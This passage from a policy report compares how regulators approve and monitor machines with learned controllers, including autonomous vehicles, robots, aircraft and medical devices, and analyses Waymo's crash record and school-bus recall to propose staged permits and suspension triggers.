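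Some countries will add their own details. China told the UN working party that its national regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. Canada has not yet written its version, and Transport Canada asked the public in *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* whether Canadian driving conditions pose risks that the UN text misses. The international motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

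### Where the EU sets numbers

The EU has had its own approval law for driverless vehicles since 2022, and Sandhu and colleagues expect it to incorporate Regulation 185 shortly. Besides audits and a safety assessment, the EU law contains fixed collision tests. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the driverless one must avoid hitting it if the time left before impact is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

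where v is the difference in speed, β is how hard the vehicle can brake, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles, the law (EUR-Lex) sets these at 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. A driverless car that is 50 km/h faster than the one cutting in must therefore avoid a collision whenever it has at least 1.41 seconds. With the same brakes, a human who took 0.75 seconds to react would need 2.06 seconds. A bus with standing passengers gets 3.05 seconds, because the formula assumes gentler braking.

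In the pedestrian tests, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact, so a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can still pass the test if it hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h.

These numbers leave less to judgement, although a manufacturer may use different ones if it can justify them. It may also choose its own criterion for the vehicle's overall risk. ETSC objected to this when the law was a draft and wanted authorities to set the acceptable level of safety. The final text still lets the manufacturer choose, and its figure of one death per 10 million hours is only a suggestion.

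EU law allows at most 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. In March, the European Commission lifted this cap for cars that park themselves, the first use to be exempted. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h in parking areas, and they must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path. Such a strict standard is practical because speeds are low and the surroundings are limited. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these cars.

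Even here, the manufacturer influences how hard the test is. The authority tests whether the car stops for the "smallest relevant object", which the law defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies that object. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore be tested with a larger dummy, unless the authority uses its power to demand more. The object is placed in up to eight locations, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. One successful stop in each of the eight would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system stops at least 69% of the time, so the authority should also require many repetitions.

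### California's permits

California adopted its current rules for self-driving vehicles in April. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy commercially. It must complete a minimum mileage at each test stage. For heavy vehicles, the total is one million miles, and the law firm Covington says 200,000 of them must be driven in California.

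The company's safety case must cover at least 14 areas chosen by the state's DMV. Some companies complained that this went beyond the definition in UL 4600, but the DMV kept the requirement. This is a big change from the federal system, in which companies have mostly published voluntary "self-assessments" that describe their products in general terms and that nobody approves.

The two law firms that summarise the rules differ on what the DMV receives. Covington says companies submit the safety case itself, while Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions a "comprehensive description" of it. An assessor cannot check the evidence from a description alone, so the DMV should ask for the full case whichever firm is right. The DMV may bring in outside experts, who would have to keep the company's information confidential.

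Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of causing an accident, injury or death. The rules don't define the term. They also require the DMV to approve a testing application that is "sufficient", but let the DMV decide what that means. This discretion lets it require more evidence for a heavy truck on a motorway than for a slow shuttle. However, a company cannot know in advance how safe its vehicle has to be, and the public cannot tell whether two companies have met the same standard. The DMV could partly fix this by publishing the reasons for each decision.

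The California DMV requires a modified permit, with further mileage and documents, for seven kinds of change, ranging from a different level of automation to different days of operation. A company that tested its cars on weekdays may need new evidence before it adds Sundays. This is sensible because the traffic differs. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions without withdrawing the permit.

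The rules may not survive in their current form. The Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court. Covington also notes that some design requirements, such as a visual indicator that the automated system is engaged, may intrude on federal powers.

### British authorisation and pilots

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The June draft principles, which set the standard of a careful and competent driver, will guide that decision. The applicant remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Law Commissions proposed that the applicant could be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them, according to a UK government policy paper.

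The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Until then, it can issue permits for pilot passenger services without a driver. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that London's transport authority, TfL, must consent to each permit in the capital but has no say over test drives. By October, TfL had not published the guidance it will use, although several companies hoped to start carrying passengers by the end of the year.

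The assembly's transport committee was not convinced by the companies' safety claims, which rest on studies of American cities. Those findings may not hold on London's older, narrower and more crowded streets, a problem known as distribution shift. The committee also heard about vehicles that hesitated or manoeuvred unexpectedly, and noted that the vehicles on trial are not accessible to wheelchair users. TfL could reasonably refuse consent because of inaccessibility alone, however well the vehicles drive. But TfL knows less about the technology than the government does, so the government should give it the evidence behind each application.

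### American self-certification and the Zoox exemption

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards tests how well an automated system drives. A company can therefore install a learned controller in an otherwise conventional car without federal approval, although it must follow state law and NHTSA can intervene later.

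Amazon's Zoox needed a federal exemption to charge for rides because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or other standard controls. NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), but Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge. It had already been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Such exemptions normally cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, while Amazon hopes to eventually build up to 10,000.

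Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles were safe on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there "really was no data behind the promises". The criticism is fair, but the problem is as much a gap in federal law as a weakness in the application. If Zoox had fitted the standard controls and met the other equipment rules, it could have used the same driving software without showing NHTSA any data first.

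Outsiders cannot easily work out how safe automated vehicles are once they are on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told reporters that most companies do not disclose how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. Companies also report many minor incidents that human drivers would not, so comparing raw crash counts would overstate how often automated vehicles crash relative to human drivers. NHTSA could have required Zoox to publish its mileage as a condition of the exemption.

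NHTSA has also proposed to let robotaxis operate without brake pedals, and in July it began a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance for automated vehicles. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN rules into federal law. Federal vehicle standards must be "specific and objective", whereas a safety case relies on an assessor's judgement.

Congress could change this, but its bills have stalled. The *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026), or SELF DRIVE Act, has been before House committees since February, and by June its supporters lacked enough agreement to advance it. The truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act went further. As Peters and colleagues explain, the provisions would give the transport department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that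 a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Robots under the EU's machinery law

Machinery law is the main law for most robots with arms in Europe. A 2006 directive applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under both, most makers assess their own machines against general safety requirements, keep a technical file and attach the CE mark. Authorities can ask to see the file after the machine is on sale.

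The new regulation makes an exception for machine learning by requiring an independent body to assess any system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes close. The exception does not apply if a learned controller moves the arm and a conventional system stops it.

Suppose the maker of the invented hospital robot sells it in Europe. If the guard is a simple force limit, the maker can probably certify the whole robot itself. If the guard uses a neural network to detect patients and stop the arm, an independent body must assess that network. The maker therefore has a good reason to choose a simple guard. But then no outsider checks the weakest parts of the argument for relying on a guard: that it can handle the unsafe commands the controller actually issues, and that no single condition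 would make both the controller and the guard fail.

The regulation also does not define "self-evolving". A maker could argue that a network that does not change after training is not self-evolving and therefore needs no independent assessment. Lawmakers probably did not intend that reading, since it would exempt nearly every learned safety system on the market.

Other requirements in the regulation address learned controllers more directly. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond the task and space its manufacturer defined, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Anyone who changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a new danger or increases an existing one, may have to take on the manufacturer's duties and assess the machine again. This can apply to software changes, so a hospital that installs a different model to give its robots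 new skills could legally become their manufacturer.

The AI Act was supposed to add duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. But the amendment that moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime also delayed these duties for other high-risk AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Even then, the Act will require only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure.

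### What the robot standards measure

The machinery law states general aims, and technical standards supply most of the detail. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It covers the robot and the workplace around it, and now includes the rules for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in ISO/TS 15066. It sets lighter requirements for a class of small robots whose arms weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 25 centimetres per second.

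Its safety functions have to meet performance levels from another standard, ISO 13849, which limits how often a function may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|
| a | 1 per 10,000 to 1 per 100,000 hours |
| b | 1 per 100,000 to 1 per 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 per 330,000 to 1 per million hours |
| d | 1 per million to 1 per 10 million hours |
| e | 1 per 10 million to 1 per 100 million hours |

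Performance level d has long been the usual requirement for industrial robots. The failure rates for these levels, like the bands in IEC 61508, mainly cover breakdowns, such as a failed relay or sensor. They do not include situations that a working guard fails to recognise.

For the invented hospital robot, a guard's failure to recognise unsafe commands matters far more than its breakdowns. Suppose the guard just reaches level d, with one breakdown per million hours, and staff test it at the start of every eight-hour shift. A breakdown would then go undetected for four hours on average. If the controller issues an unsafe command every 100 hours, there is a 4% chance that one arrives in that time. Assuming that every unsafe command that gets through does serious harm, breakdowns would cause 0.04 serious failures per million hours. If the guard also fails to recognise one unsafe command in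 10,000 while working properly, that would cause one serious failure per million hours. The certificate for level d would therefore cover only about 4% of the total risk.

ISO 13849 also requires engineers to specify and test safety software systematically, but those methods assume that somebody wrote the rules the software follows. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions, but it contains no requirements that an assessor could certify against.

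ISO 10218 would not cover the hospital robot anyway, since it is for industry and excludes healthcare and consumer robots. The closest standard is ISO 13482, which covers robots that help people in daily life. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, argues that ISO 13482, despite a 2025 update, does not account for the large general-purpose models that now control many robots.

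### Robots that balance, and robots at home

Stopping can make a humanoid fall, so ISO is working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep themselves upright. The standard is unfinished (although Ingold describes it as if it were complete), so makers have no agreed test for whether a humanoid can stop without falling on somebody. It will not cover robots used in homes.

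Home robots are already on sale. Ingold reports that Unitree sells a humanoid for $4,900, and that Figure AI began testing one in homes in late 2025. In the EU, such robots count as machinery, so their makers must at least prepare a technical file. In the United States, they need no approval before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products, but it has no mandatory standard for home robots with AI. The commission has acknowledged that testing before sale is not enough for products that keep learning from their owners.

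According to Ingold, Figure's robot can learn in real time. The UN rules are based on the assumption that a car will not, even though cars have safeguards such as brakes, a licensed operator and a highway code. The United States currently has no comparable restriction on a robot that changes its behaviour in a kitchen with small children.

Ingold proposes four tiers of requirements, with smart speakers in the lowest and humanoids that care for children, the elderly or the sick in the highest. Robots in the higher tiers would need an assessment before sale. The tiers are a sensible way to decide which robots need the most scrutiny, but Ingold does not say what evidence each tier should require or how safe a robot would have to be. He also thinks new federal rules are unlikely in the near term because the current US administration opposes regulation.

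### Aircraft

Aviation authorities have numerical safety limits but no settled way to show that a learned model meets them. The European agency, EASA, has proposed a process called learning assurance. The developer defines the operating conditions and the performance the model needs, then shows that the training and test data cover those conditions. The test data, such as images or measurements, must stay separate from the training data. After training, the developer tests the model on this separate data, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer, and tests it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.

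The pass mark comes from existing aviation rules, which require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. Testing the model alone can't show that it comes close to meeting the strictest limits. Suppose a network that finds runways in camera images makes no mistakes on 300,000 independent test images. By the zero-failure rule, it could still make one mistake per 100,000 images. At one image per second, that would be one mistake about every 28 hours, whereas a catastrophic failure must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single mistake need not cause an accident, but other equipment would have to catch nearly all of them.

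EASA's requirements are still drafts. The American authority, the FAA, has not proposed comparable rules. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-risk functions and relying on existing certification processes where possible, so the FAA and each applicant have to agree on the evidence for each project. The unfinished industry standard ED-324 should eventually give both authorities a common method for the less critical functions.

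Small drones have simpler rules. Under the FAA's Part 107, an ordinary commercial drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, stay within sight and normally fly no higher than 400 feet, and a remote pilot must be able to take control. Ingold recommends this approach as a model for robots. It works because it limits the harm a drone can do and keeps a person in charge, so the FAA needs little evidence about the software. A regulator could similarly limit a home robot's weight, speed and strength. But this approach would not be enough for many useful jobs, such as caring for people, which a robot can't do if it isn't allowed near them.

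### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger powers than most authorities that oversee robots, because it can keep a risky device off the market until it has reviewed the evidence. How much evidence it requires depends on how dangerous and novel the device is. A maker can often get clearance by showing that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, and many surgical robots have reached the market this way. A high-risk device needs stronger evidence of its own safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials.

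The FDA has no separate review route for devices that act autonomously. It has cleared robots that cut bone by themselves, but they follow a path the surgeon approved before the operation, and the surgeon can stop them. SRT-H, an experimental system that placed clips and cut tissue on pig gallbladders, chose its own movements as it worked. No similar device is on sale to compare it with, so a commercial version would probably need clinical trials as well as tests on organs outside the body.

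In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines eye photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Before the trial, the developers and the FDA agreed on targets of 85% for detecting the disease and 82.5% for correctly clearing patients without it. In 819 patients, the system achieved about 87% and 91%. The lower confidence bound on the detection rate was only about 82%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above the target. A regulator that wants that assurance has to require the lower bound to exceed the target.

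In 2023 guidance, the FDA asks makers of devices that adjust treatment automatically from sensor readings, such as some insulin pumps, to consider what happens when a sensor fails, when a patient responds unusually and when the device has to return control to a person. The same questions would apply to a surgical robot with a learned controller, but there would be less time to respond to a problem.

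The FDA also has the clearest system for updates. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without applying again. If the hypothetical hospital robot were a medical device, its plan might allow retraining on new kinds of cup, provided that each version completed 299 handovers without a failure and the guard passed its tests again. Helping patients out of bed would be a new use, so it would need a new application.

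A robot that only delivers drinks is probably not a medical device, because it does not diagnose or treat anything. If so, it would need no federal approval before use in an American hospital. Workplace safety law would protect nurses, but it has no specific standard for robots and does not cover patients. If the maker advertised the same robot as a treatment aid, the FDA could demand evidence first, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

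### One model under several regimes

| Regime | Pass mark | Main evidence | Who checks | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, expected in January 2027 | As safe as a competent and careful driver | Safety management, three kinds of test, safety case | Approval authority | No learning while driving; trigger for reassessment unsettled |
| EU law on driverless vehicles | Fixed collision tests and no unreasonable risk | Tests, simulation, audit | Approval authority | Authority decides whether to extend the approval |
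| California | No "unreasonable risk", undefined | Mileage, safety case | DMV | Seven kinds of change need a modified permit |
| Britain, not fully in force | As safe as a careful and competent driver (draft) | Assessment of driving and of the company | Government; TfL must consent to London pilots | Depends on the terms of the authorisation |
| US federal vehicle law | Equipment standards only | Maker's own certification | Maker, then NHTSA | No approval needed |
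| EU machinery law, from January 2027 | General safety requirements | Technical file | Maker, or an independent body for learned safety functions | New assessment after a substantial unplanned change |
| Aviation, in draft for machine learning | Failure limits that depend on severity | Learning assurance | EASA or FAA | Frozen model; changes need approval |
| FDA | Safe and effective, or equivalent to an existing device | Laboratory tests, often clinical trials | FDA | Allowed within an agreed plan |
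| US home robots | No mandatory robot standard | None before sale | Maker | No approval needed |

A general-purpose robot model does not belong to any one row, because each regime assesses the finished machine and the same model might control a factory arm, a hospital robot and a humanoid in someone's kitchen. Sidewalk delivery robots may not fit either. The UN's experts concluded that these robots and urban shuttles might need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

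The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models mainly to document their models and to give information to the companies that build on them. The Commission's guidance identifies these models by their ability to generate language, images or video, so a planner that gives a robot written instructions could qualify, while a controller that outputs only joint movements might not. The duties do not set a limit on physical harm.

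Car regulators are considering a closer equivalent. In October, Britain presented the case for approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. An authority could then assess the system once rather than again for every car that uses it. The British paper also notes that some requirements are hard to divide between the system's maker and the carmaker, that either company could withhold information from the other, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible.

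All of these problems would be worse for robots. Driving systems control similar vehicles on similar roads, but the safety of a robot model depends heavily on the arm, the gripper, the load and the people nearby. A single assessment of how the supplier trains, tests and updates the model could be useful, but the authority would still have to test the model on each kind of robot.

Until regulators can do this, the robot's maker has to get the evidence from its supplier. The EU's March amendment on driverless vehicles offers a template. It requires the manufacturer to ensure, through contracts or similar arrangements, that its suppliers also meet the safety management rules. The maker of a hospital robot should insist on a contract that gives it notice of every change to the model, access to the supplier's test results, and the right to keep using the old version until it has tested the new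 one. If the supplier prohibits safety-critical use, as Google DeepMind does for its robotics models, the maker should not build the robot on that model.

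## What should happen after approval?

When regulators approve a machine, they predict from limited tests that it will be safe enough in service. They then have to check that prediction and limit the harm if it was wrong. Waymo's robotaxis have the longest public record. It includes very low crash rates and a dangerous fault that those rates did not reveal.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

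| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (55 fewer) |
| Any airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% (357 fewer) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (841 fewer) |

Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter, but the true reduction is still probably between 85% and 99%.

To build the benchmark, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have higher crash rates. It also raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes or airbag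 deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found significantly fewer crashes in all three categories. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than among human drivers, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent. In the newer data, rear-end crashes with injuries are only 48% below the benchmark and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

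### Testing the record

Waymo chose the method and wrote the study, but it took the crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer with injuries.

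The IIHS comparison also has weaknesses. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so slower roads may explain part of the difference. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. On the second point, Waymo says that airbags go off even in empty cars and that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

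The choice of average drivers as the benchmark matters more. Teoh and colleagues warn that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's cars, those drivers would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. Some may be that good, so although the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars outperform the average driver, it doesn't settle whether they meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

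Waymo also combines every software version in one figure, so a bad update could go unnoticed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that the cars drove over 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026, or about 14 million a month. If an update made them as dangerous as human drivers for a month, they would have about three serious crashes, as many as in all the years before. But the cumulative reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 95% to 90%. Regulators should therefore ask for crash and mileage figures for each software version.

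Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they don't depend on anyone calling the police. A study of 25 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. But Waymo wrote the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, according to NBC Bay Area, so it is not independent.

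### Too few miles to compare deaths

RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human rate. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, and Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports another that September. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Involvement does not imply fault, but RAND's benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. With two fatal crashes, RAND's method requires about 580 million miles.

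RAND used a national average that includes motorways. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison because they cover human drivers in Waymo's cities, who were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars have been involved in two, and if their rate were the same as the human one, the chance of two or fewer would be 6%. Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers are, but the evidence falls just short of 95% confidence. A third fatal crash would weaken it considerably, because the chance of three or fewer at the human rate is 15%.

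### What the record says about other companies

Waymo's results are not evidence about Zoox, Tesla or any other company, since each has its own sensors, software and operating conditions. Teoh and colleagues add that the results may not apply even to the next cities Waymo enters. They counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise that were serious enough to report, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage.

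Even Waymo publishes its mileage only voluntarily. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues had to sort 1,692 federal records by hand into 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. The researchers want every company to report its miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. This would be little extra work for companies, since they already know where their cars have been.

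### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report about it. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded many more cases, which the school district reported to the police, according to Education Week (2026).

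NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as being in the bus's way. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself.

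Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. No car had hit anyone, so the fault would not have appeared in even a complete crash database.

The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fix could not have prevented this mistake, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on because of the assistant's answer. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating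 another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix. This does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the fault had been on the road for only about nine weeks before the fix, while schools were open for roughly 40 weeks between the fix and the inquiry. If there had been 20 violations before the fix and 30 after (invented figures), most would have come after it even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds.

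Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't check this. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The fix did not end the violations, and the public evidence doesn't show how much it reduced them. To find out, investigators need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA requested that number, along with the software version and video for each incident, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). A regulator could make providing this information a standing condition of approval instead of requesting it after children have been in danger.

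### Restrict first, repair afterwards

Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses for eight weeks after the first known case, while the company's engineers looked for the cause and installed the fix. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop offering rides when children were travelling to and from school. Pausing service during those hours would have removed most of the danger, even before the engineers found the cause.

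Waymo acted much faster in another case. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove at reduced speed into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had not yet developed a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

A restriction can also be too narrow. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo suspended freeway driving there, but in May its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area seven times, as Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports. The company later restricted freeway driving more widely and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Since cars in both places ran the same system, a restriction after the Phoenix incidents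 should have applied to both until Waymo could show that the cause was local.

### Permission in stages

A regulator can prepare for such faults by approving a machine in stages. The maker starts with a few machines in narrow conditions, and the regulator specifies in the permit what evidence would allow more machines or wider conditions. For the invented hospital robot, the stages might look like this.

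| Stage | Robots | Conditions | Evidence needed to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Lidded drinks on two wards, by day | 10,000 hours (six months) with no guard misses and no rise in unsafe commands |
| 2 | 30 | Six wards, day and night | The same over 60,000 hours (one year), with separate results for nights |
| 3 | 100 | Every ward that has passed its own tests | A new application for any other task |

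Stage 1 limits the harm if the assessors were badly wrong. A robot with 100 times the permitted rate of serious failures would cause one on average in the 10,000 hours of stage 1, compared with 20 in a year with the full fleet.

Running for 10,000 hours without a serious failure is weak evidence for expansion, because it is compatible with up to 300 serious failures per million hours. The decision has to rest on more common events, such as unsafe commands. The controller is expected to issue about 100 of these in stage 1, and reviewers can check from the recordings whether the guard stopped every one. Regulators should not let the maker expand merely because six months have passed.

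Restrictions should take effect automatically. Otherwise, the regulator has to prove a danger while people remain exposed to it. If the permit says that all robots return to daytime work after one misses a guard at night, the change happens without a hearing. The maker can appeal while the robots work under the narrower conditions.

### When to suspend the fleet

The hypothetical fleet of 100 robots would average 0.2 serious failures a year if it were at its limit of one per million hours. The table gives the chance of at least one, and of at least two, serious failures in a year at that rate.

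| True rate of the invented robot | Expected serious failures a year | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the limit | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02% |
| At the limit | 0.2 | 18% | 1.8% |
| Ten times the limit | 2 | 86% | 59% |

The regulator could suspend the whole fleet after two serious failures in one year, since an acceptable robot would be very unlikely to have that many. This rule would still produce some false alarms. Over ten years, a robot exactly at the limit has a 16% chance of two failures in the same calendar year and a 26% chance of two within some 12-month period. The regulator should decide in advance whether "one year" means a calendar year or any 12-month period.

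A single serious failure is weak evidence about the overall failure rate, but it may reveal a specific danger. After such a failure, all robots should stop doing that task until investigators know the cause. For example, if a robot's arm crushes a patient's hand against a bed rail, the hospital could stop deliveries to beds and let the robots leave drinks at the nurses' station.

Some injuries will be entirely someone else's fault. In a review of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, Understanding AI found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But the maker has an interest in blaming others, so a failure should count against the machine until an outside investigator finds that the machine wasn't at fault.

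Suspending a fleet needlessly can also kill people. If Waymo stopped and average human drivers drove its 14 million miles a month instead, there would be about 44 more injury crashes each month, three of them serious, judging by Waymo's own figures. It would have been much better to keep the cars away from school buses than to take them all off the road. Suspending the hospital robots would do less harm, because porters could deliver drinks again.

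### Earlier warnings

The suspension trigger is slow. Even at ten times the limit, the fleet has a 41% chance of going a year without setting it off. Unsafe commands are common enough to give a much earlier warning. The hypothetical fleet normally issues about 38 a week. If they occur independently, a trigger set at 60 a week would produce a false alarm about once every 25 years, but would have about a 98% chance of detecting a doubled rate within the first week.

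Real unsafe commands would probably cluster, perhaps because a ward is short-staffed or has a new type of cup, so the trigger should allow for normal variation between weeks. A lower trigger is needed too. If the guard records only ten unsafe commands in a week, the controller may have improved, or the guard's sensor may have failed. Engineers can find out which by staging a few unsafe commands.

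Near misses and minor injuries deserve the same attention as serious crashes, because luck often determines how badly someone gets hurt. In January, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Waymo's three serious crashes do not include this one, but investigators should still ask whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there.

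If each reported near miss brings the maker closer to suspension, that can discourage honest reporting. The regulator should therefore get the counts from independent sensors where possible. In Austin, for example, the school district owned the cameras, so Waymo could not control what they recorded. The regulator should also punish concealing a near miss more severely than the near miss itself.

### Reporting duties

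Under the new UN rules, manufacturers will have to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues say the reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the approved conditions. A car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus may not fit any of these categories. Annual data would also arrive too late to reveal a fault that appears and spreads within weeks.

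California covers such cases better. According to Covington, companies must report miles driven, collisions, certain system failures, immobilised vehicles and breaches of traffic law, though the exact duties depend on their permit. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break the law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and avoid it.

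The hypothetical hospital should report any serious failure or guard miss the same day. Its weekly counts should include the hours each software version ran on each ward, because otherwise the regulator could mistake an increase caused by heavier use for a sign that the machines had become more dangerous.

### Which updates need new evidence?

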